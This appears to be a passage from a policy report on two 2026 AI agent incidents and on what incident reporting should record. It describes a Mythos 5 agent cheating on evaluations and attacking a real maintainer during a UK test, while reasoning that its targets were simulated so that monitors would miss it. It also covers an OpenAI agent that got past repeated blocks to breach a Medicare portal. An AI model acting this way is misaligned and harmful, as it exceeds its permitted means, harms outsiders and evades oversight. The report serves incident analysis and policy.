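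AISI had also had a warning, having reported on 21 July, four days before the test began, that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating on a test is much less serious than targeting a stranger, but in both cases an agent goes beyond its permitted means to complete a task. Four days was too little time to redesign the tests, but AISI must have made the observations behind the report earlier.

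Other features of the test made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by legitimate means. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in runs where they had everything they needed. Out-Law also notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

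### Testing the remedy

An obvious new guideline would be to tell agents explicitly what is off limits. AISI tested something close to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let it continue.

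When they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition worked far better than the information, but a 12% failure rate is too high for a measure that protects strangers. With only 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The instruction might work better in the main prompt, where testers would normally put it, than in a summary.

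Unlike most evidence about guidance, this experiment tested how well a specific measure reduced a specific dangerous behaviour. This was possible because the behaviour was common. The same approach would suit other measures, provided that the model does not detect the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their work because it did so too often.

The investigation also cast doubt on a second possible remedy, having an automated monitor read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued, on bad grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Anthropic had noted after an earlier incident that its monitor would probably not have flagged similar behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the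 model says it believes that nothing is real. If testers had dismissed such behaviour in earlier simulations as play-acting, they would have missed a useful precursor.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It then resumed most testing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and set conditions for stopping a test.

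These changes address the causes that AISI identified, and AISI could measure how well they work. If it repeated the 122 runs in a simulation under the new arrangements and saw no unsanctioned actions, the upper bound on the rate of such actions would be about 2.5% per run. In July, 8% of runs were affected. This comparison assumes that runs are independent, but the July runs were not, because later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

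### The Medicare breach

The other incident happened earlier but became public later. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

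Information Age reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released in parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
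| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

Existing guidance had named this kind of failure, but only in general terms. The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess. But "loss of control" suggests something much more dramatic than an agent getting round a restriction while looking up health statistics. An engineer could take the risk seriously and still see no reason to restrict an agent doing such harmless research. The ten incident practices from NIST and the American security agencies are closer to this case because they concern actions that agents take without instruction during training and testing.

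Preventing the breach and reporting it were separate tasks, and each went wrong in a different way. The agent got past repeated blocks, and OpenAI discovered this only in a later review. A rule that an agent must stop at a block, enforced by the software around it, might have prevented the breach. The sources don't establish whether OpenAI had such a rule and the agent broke it, or had none, so we can't tell from them whether the guidance needed to be rewritten or enforced.

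There is more evidence about the reporting. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false alarm would waste the agency's time. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Australia's prime minister said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". If so, the procedure was at least partly at fault, not just the people who carried it out.

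There were also delays on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff were supposed to check once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning and staff saw it almost 36 hours later, so they apparently missed a daily check or overlooked the email. It then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. Officials in RAND's invented emergencies had similar trouble with escalation. The government also promised to examine why its own systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

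On 16 September, six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, and OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of them "as soon as possible". That phrase sets no deadline, so a company could spend another 29 days checking its facts and sincerely believe it had complied. The framework also concerns what OpenAI publishes, but Australia was angered by the delay in telling the victim privately. A fixed deadline for private notice, such as three days after discovery, would be easier to follow and to check.

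Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government responds to cyber incidents involving AI. Britain's AI minister cited the Australian case when announcing that the UK would also develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. One near miss may improve two governments' guidance, but neither can know whether its new procedures work until it rehearses them or uses them in a real incident.

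### How many near misses were there?

Analysts would have to decide how to count these incidents before using them in a precursor calculation. The British test produced 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, but AISI says that most came from a single sustained line of activity. The public AI Incident Database lists the whole affair as one entry, *Incident 1633* (2026). If analysts gave each event a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the total would be 0.019 counting by action, 0.010 counting by run and 0.001 counting the whole affair as one event.

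They would also need a comparable measure of exposure. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one in 47,000 runs, compared with one in 12 in AISI's test. These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the testing was, because they measure different things. AISI ran one hard challenge with internet access, and counted lesser actions as well as break-ins. Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of test, and its models were not supposed to have internet access.

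Anthropic later ran a wider search, in which a model reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew of by then. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each case a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, so they are closer to one fault observed four times than to four independent near misses. AISI has also been searching its past tests, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

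These searches are valuable because they provide a denominator, the number of transcripts read. If a company reports four incidents without giving that number, nobody can tell whether incidents are rare or the company hardly looked.

### What incident reports would have to record

Existing reports usually explain what the AI did and what harm resulted. To learn about guidance from many incidents, researchers would need more:

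- The report should name the guidance in force at the time, including its version, and quote the instruction that applied. If there was none, it should say so.
- It should state whether staff followed that instruction and give the evidence, such as a log or a signed decision. Otherwise, companies may blame individual staff for a bad rule, or a rule for careless staff.
- It should list which safeguards failed, which one stopped the incident, and whether that one worked by design or by luck.
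- It should give the number of runs or hours in which the same thing could have happened, and explain how investigators searched them.
- Several people from outside the company should separately estimate how likely the incident was to become much worse. Their individual estimates should stay in the record.
- A follow-up should record what the company changed and whether the same failure happened again.

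The maintainer who rejected the code in July was doing a normal part of the job, but AISI had not arranged for that protection and could not rely on it. A report that recorded only "no harm" would not distinguish this near miss, where luck prevented the harm, from one where a tested safeguard did.

With a few hundred such reports, researchers could calculate how many incidents happened even though people had followed the relevant instruction. Suppose that in 100 incidents, staff had ignored an instruction in 60, followed it in 10, and faced a danger that no guidance mentioned in 30. This would suggest working on enforcement and coverage before rewriting the existing instructions. It would not prove that the instructions were effective, because the reports leave out the days on which nothing happened, and researchers also need to know how often people follow an instruction on those days. If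 staff followed an instruction 90% of the time and it had no effect, they should have been following it in about 90% of the incidents it covered. A much lower share, like the 10 out of 70 here, would be evidence that it worked.

Companies have reasons not to volunteer this information. An admission that staff ignored a safety rule could be used against them in court, and admitting that the rule was bad could embarrass the people who wrote it. Aviation handles this with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the American regulator. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, so the system receives reports of many errors that would otherwise stay hidden. A similar scheme for AI would have to protect those who honestly report near misses without excusing serious negligence.

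### What the law requires

Current law mostly covers incidents that have already caused serious harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the first report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It isn't clear that either 2026 incident would have qualified, even if it had happened in Europe.

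California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require that someone was actually injured or that a catastrophic risk occurred. One category is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The false identities in the British test were aimed at a stranger, so they would probably fall outside this category too.

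Britain has no single law on AI, and AISI's findings and guidance are not binding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* explains. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accepts that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now arise during a model's development. AISI proposes to work with industry on voluntary best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

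Australia plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and its taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime under existing law. A duty to report only incidents that cause serious harm would not have covered that breach. Legislators who want evidence about guidance would have to define a reportable near miss by what the AI system did, such as accessing a computer system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt.
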